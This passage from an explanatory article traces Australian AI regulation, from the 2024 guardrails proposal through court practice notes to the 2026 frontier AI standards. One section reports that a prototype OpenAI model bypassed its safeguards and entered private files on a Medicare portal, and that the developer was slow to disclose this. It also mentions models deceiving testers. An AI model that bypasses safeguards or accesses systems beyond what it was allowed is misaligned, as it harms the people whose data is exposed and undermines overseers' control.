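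The guide also tells solicitors to find out what data a tool was trained on, but a small firm may have little power to make a large vendor answer. Guardrail 8 would have required developers to give deployers that information, subject to protection for trade secrets. In its letter, the Law Society supported guardrail 8 only in general terms and missed the chance to say how much it would help its own members.

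### Court rules in 2026

Courts continued to write their own rules. The Local Court of NSW's *Practice Note* (2026) adopted the Supreme Court's note, SC Gen 23, from 12 January, extending its approach to the state's busiest court. The Supreme Court was meanwhile reconsidering the note. Chief Justice Bell (2025), in *Use of Generative AI*, had invited submissions by 18 December 2025. The UNSW Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession's list of court rules, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), still marked the note as under review on 9 June.

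Bell has defended the note's strictness, saying in Lawyers Weekly's *Chief Justice not ready to scrap restrictive Gen AI rule* that he was "unapologetic" about taking a more cautious approach than other jurisdictions. He was still monitoring the issues that had led him to it, however.

The Federal Court released its own practice note in April. barnoldlaw (2026), in *GenAI*, reports that the note covers the benefits of AI and lawyers' disclosure obligations, and urges particular caution with pleadings, evidence and confidential material. The Law Society of NSW had sent the Law Council early comments on the court's plans the previous year, in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Court of Australia* (2025).

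The Supreme Court of Victoria (2026) was more welcoming in a note that began on 14 May. It acknowledged the risks but said AI can improve access to justice, and it allows people to prepare court documents with AI if they follow the note. The Federal Circuit and Family Court of Australia's *Practice and procedure update* (2026) announced a practice direction on 29 May for parties, lawyers and private experts.

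Two more sets of rules followed later in the year. In September, Carolino (2026) reported in *Administrative Review Tribunal adopts practice direction on generative AI use in proceedings* that the federal tribunal had adopted a practice direction and that lawyers who breach their professional obligations may face regulatory action. In October, Carolino (2026) reported in *Tasmania Supreme Court releases guidelines for generative AI use* that lawyers who ignore the court's guidelines may face disciplinary proceedings or have to pay costs personally.

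## What did the government do with the proposal?

The government has not passed the ten guardrails into law. It made no decision on them for about a year after the consultation, then chose in late 2025 to rely on existing laws. In 2026 it returned to mandatory rules, but only for the companies that build the most capable AI models.

### The Senate committee's call for a new Act

The Senate's Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence, whose inquiry the Law Society had written about in May 2024, published its final report that November. According to iTnews' *Gov should regulate 'high-risk' uses of AI, inquiry finds*, the main one of its 13 recommendations was for "new whole-of-economy, dedicated legislation to regulate high-risk uses of AI". This was close to option 3.

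Like the Law Society, the committee also wanted a non-exhaustive list of high-risk uses. But the Law Society's examples would have illustrated broad principles, while the committee wanted the law to define each listed use explicitly. The committee's list would also have included general-purpose models, such as the one behind ChatGPT. These fit awkwardly in a list of uses, because people can use the same model for anything from recipes to medical advice. The department had avoided this problem by putting general-purpose models in a separate category.

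Senators from the Coalition, the conservative opposition, dissented. In *Dissenting report*, James McGrath (not the Law Society's Brett McGrath) and Reynolds called AI governance one of the century's greatest policy challenges. They wanted any framework to protect cyber security, intellectual property, national security and democratic institutions without limiting the opportunities AI offers.

The government did not reply to the committee until 1 April 2026, more than 16 months later.

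### Why the government fell back on existing laws

The Productivity Commission had recommended that the government pause work on the guardrails. By the end of 2025 the government had gone further. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, later wrote that the government had "dumped" its plans for a dedicated AI Act.

In October 2025 the National AI Centre, a government body that helps businesses use AI, released its *Guidance for AI Adoption*, the successor to the Voluntary AI Safety Standard, along with practical resources such as editable policy templates. The department had presented the 2024 standard as a way to prepare for binding rules, but within two months of the new guidance's release, the government no longer planned to introduce general binding rules.

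On 25 November ministers announced an AI Safety Institute. In *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, Ayres and Charlton said it would evaluate emerging AI capabilities, share information and support timely action on risks. The government gave it A$29.8 million over four years to test frontier models and advise ministers and regulators, but no enforcement powers.

The Australian Government then released the National AI Plan on 2 December. According to the plan's safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe*, the institute's job included advising existing regulators so that they could hold AI companies to Australian law. The government said it wanted regulation that gave businesses certainty and could respond quickly to new challenges.

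The Australian Government (2026) explained its reasons most fully in its belated reply to the Senate committee. It argued that Australia already had strong protections in economy-wide laws, including those on privacy, consumer protection, discrimination, online safety and workplace safety. It said it would keep those laws as the foundation and change them where necessary. It also wanted to align Australian rules with international ones, to "reduce regulatory friction and support innovation".

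The argument works well for some harms. An employer that unlawfully discriminates against a job applicant should not escape liability because it used software to sort applicants, and medical device regulators already oversee AI in their field. The argument is weaker for the problems the department identified in 2024, which were that many laws put duties on deployers rather than developers and apply only after harm has occurred. An AI Safety Institute can tell a regulator that a model is dangerous, but the regulator still needs a law that applies to the company that built it. In its reply, the government did not explain why it no longer found the department's argument persuasive.

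Most of the safety measures in the reply deal with particular harms, such as sexually explicit deepfakes and "nudify" apps. The ten guardrails are not among the measures. The closest to a general preventive duty was a planned digital duty of care, which would require technology companies to have systems to prevent a range of online harms.

The government was also developing rules for automated decisions in federal services, after a royal commission into Robodebt, the discredited automated scheme for recovering welfare debts. These rules could give people dealing with a federal agency some of the transparency proposed in guardrail 6, but they would not help a job applicant rejected by a private employer's software.

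Critics thought voluntary measures had achieved little. In July 2026, just after the government changed course, Kimberlee Weatherall, who jointly runs a research centre on AI governance at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that "merely aspiration and voluntary standards aren't doing a lot".

### The July 2026 change of course

In a speech at the University of Sydney on 15 July 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced national rules called the Australian Standards for AI. He said it was "only natural" that the government had so far dealt with AI issue by issue and sector by sector, but that it now wanted a coordinated national approach. The government planned to bring legislation to Parliament in early 2027. A new Office of AI in the prime minister's department would coordinate the design of the standards.

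The announcement was mainly about infrastructure and copyright. In *AI in Australia's interests*, Albanese, Ayres and Charlton promised that large data centres would be legally required to underwrite their own new power supply. Operators would also pay the full cost of connecting to the grid, cut their power use when the grid needed it and use water efficiently. In return, the government offered them faster approvals. It also said no company should train AI on Australian creative work without the artist's control.

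Testing of AI models barely featured. The government was considering AI legislation again, but had not yet returned to the guardrails.

It came closer on 20 July, when six ministers published a list of consumer safety priorities. Rowland, Wells and colleagues, in *AI Consumer safety priorities*, set out five areas of work:

- legislating the digital duty of care;
- consulting on a second round of privacy reform;
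- pursuing AI safety at work through a forum of government, employers and unions;
- examining whether consumer law deals with risks such as retail surveillance pricing and purchases by AI agents;
- developing the framework for automated decisions in federal agencies.

The first item was a commitment to legislate, and the rest were promises to consult, examine or develop. Much of the list had already appeared in the April reply to the Senate. Fraser, a legal academic at Queensland University of Technology, welcomed the renewed energy around AI governance.

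The law firm Baker McKenzie concluded that purpose-built AI regulation was "back on the horizon". Parliament also returned to the subject on 20 August, when it appointed a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence to examine, among other things, whether existing laws were adequate. The committee was due to report on 30 November.

### An OpenAI model enters a Medicare portal

In June 2026, before any of these announcements, a prototype OpenAI model broke into an Australian government website. The model was still in training when it bypassed its safeguards, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). It tried to access a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and got past restrictions into a section that held private files.

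OpenAI did not tell the government until September, when it wrote to a generic email inbox that staff checked once a day. The company has said the breach was unintentional. Albanese called it "completely unacceptable" but described its direct consequences as minor. The three-month delay is probably a better argument for new law than the breach itself, because the government could not investigate an intrusion it didn't know about.

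The government first looked at its own defences. Officials said on 29 September that departments had to urgently review the security of outdated computer systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026). The government also commissioned a rapid review of how it handles cyber incidents caused by AI. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) reports that the prime minister's department ran this review with several other agencies, including Services Australia, whose portal the model had entered. The review was therefore not fully independent of the bodies it concerned.

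On 10 November the government published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted all of them. It did not release the full report, including the evidence behind the recommendations. Albanese suggested the reason was national security.

Some of the recommendations the government accepted only ask it to "consider" a change, so accepting them did not commit it to making that change. One such change is a requirement to report cyber incidents and "misaligned behaviour", meaning AI conduct that the developer did not intend, within a set time. Another is criminal law reform. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes a possible "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply if a company's model did something harmful and the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop it.

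Such an offence would deal with the difficulty that many crimes depend on what somebody knew or intended, while a developer may honestly say that nobody at the company told the model to break in. Tony Burke, the minister for cybersecurity and home affairs, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". When a reporter asked Albanese whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law, he did not answer directly.

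### Six standards and a regulator

At the same press conference Albanese went further than the review on reporting, and announced that it would be compulsory. It is one of six standards for frontier AI companies, which So (2026), in *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*, lists. The companies would have to:

- maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment;
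- identify and reduce major risks from their models;
- notify the government of cybersecurity incidents;
- allow independent assessment of their models;
- publish and maintain frameworks for safety and security;
- respond as the technology and the rules change.

A new regulator would enforce the standards and could impose "significant penalties". Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that legislation will create the regulator, though some news reports described it as already established. The government plans to put the six standards in the same legislation as the data centre and copyright rules it promised in July.

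OpenAI said it would work with the government on the drafting. Anna-Maria Arabia, the chief executive of the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, welcomed the standards but thought the regulator would be effective only if Australia joined the frontier AI supply chain. She wanted the country to attract the computing used to train models, and said copyright licensing was the main barrier. The regulator would probably have more influence over companies that train models in Australia, but the government's promised protection for artists could lead those companies to train elsewhere.

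### How the standards differ from the guardrails

| | Guardrails proposed in 2024 | Standards announced in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Developers and deployers of high-risk AI, and possibly of every general-purpose model | Frontier AI companies operating in Australia |
| What triggers them | A high-risk use, or the general-purpose nature of the model | Being a frontier AI company |
| Evaluation | Conformity assessment before release and periodically, perhaps by the developer itself | Independent assessment by the AI Safety Institute |
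| Incidents | No separate guardrail on reporting to government | Rapid, mandatory notice to government |
| Enforcement | Existing regulators or a new one, depending on the option | A new regulator with significant penalties, and possibly criminal offences |

The guardrails and the 2026 standards differ most in coverage. The guardrails would have imposed duties on a recruitment firm that screens CVs with specialised software and on the software's developer. The 2026 standards impose duties on either one only if it is a frontier company. The same limit applies to the cases the department used in 2024 to show that AI does harm, such as the false facial recognition match and Amazon's recruiting tool, which involved specialised systems.

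The six standards include rough equivalents of the first four guardrails, on accountability, risk, security and testing, but not of those on human control, telling people about AI decisions or letting them challenge the results. The government now mainly wants to stop powerful models from causing serious security and safety failures. Someone who thinks a bank's software treated them unfairly will have to rely on existing law, including the new privacy disclosure duty.

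For frontier companies, though, the new duties may start earlier. The security standard applies throughout development, so it would cover a prototype. The department designed the conformity assessment for systems about to go on the market. The model that entered the Medicare portal was still in training, so the assessment would not yet have been due, but the guardrails on risk and security might have covered it.

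The standards apply to companies "operating in Australia", so they might not cover a prototype that could reach an Australian website if a foreign laboratory with no Australian business trained it. Parliament will also need to define a frontier company. The department left a similar question open in 2024 when it asked which general-purpose models to cover.

The department left open who would assess AI systems, and the government has now chosen a public body to assess frontier models. This fits the Law Society's view that companies should not certify themselves. But the announced standard only requires companies to give assessors access, not to pass the assessment, whereas under guardrail 10 a system would have needed a certificate of compliance. The government has not explained whether the regulator could delay or block a release after a bad result.

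The AI Safety Institute may also struggle to do the work. The government set its original funding, about A$7.5 million a year, before giving it this role. The Australian Computer Society asked the government to set clear capability requirements for the people who test models and investigate incidents. Its chief executive asked, "Where are those people in the plan?" The Law Society had raised much the same concern in 2024, when it wanted accredited people to do the testing.

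The reporting duty is new, but it may be narrower than the one the review proposed. The announced standard covers cybersecurity incidents, while the review also mentioned misaligned behaviour, which could include a model deceiving its testers without breaking into anything. The review called for a deadline, but the government has so far promised only that notice will be rapid.

### Which of the 2024 options does the plan resemble?

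The plan for frontier companies most resembles option 3, a new AI Act. The legislation would be enforceable in its own right, put duties directly on developers and have a dedicated regulator.

The 2026 plan is narrower than Option 3, which would have applied one definition of high-risk AI across the whole economy, to those who use AI as well as those who build it. The plan covers only a small group of companies, chosen by what they build. This should reduce the overlap with existing laws that the Law Society feared, since few of those laws deal with how a company trains a frontier model. It also brings the plan closer to the limited AI-specific laws in which the Law Council saw merit in 2024.

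For everyone else, the government is still following something like option 1. The Attorney-General leads separate projects on privacy law and the rules for federal agencies, and an assistant minister leads a third on consumer law.
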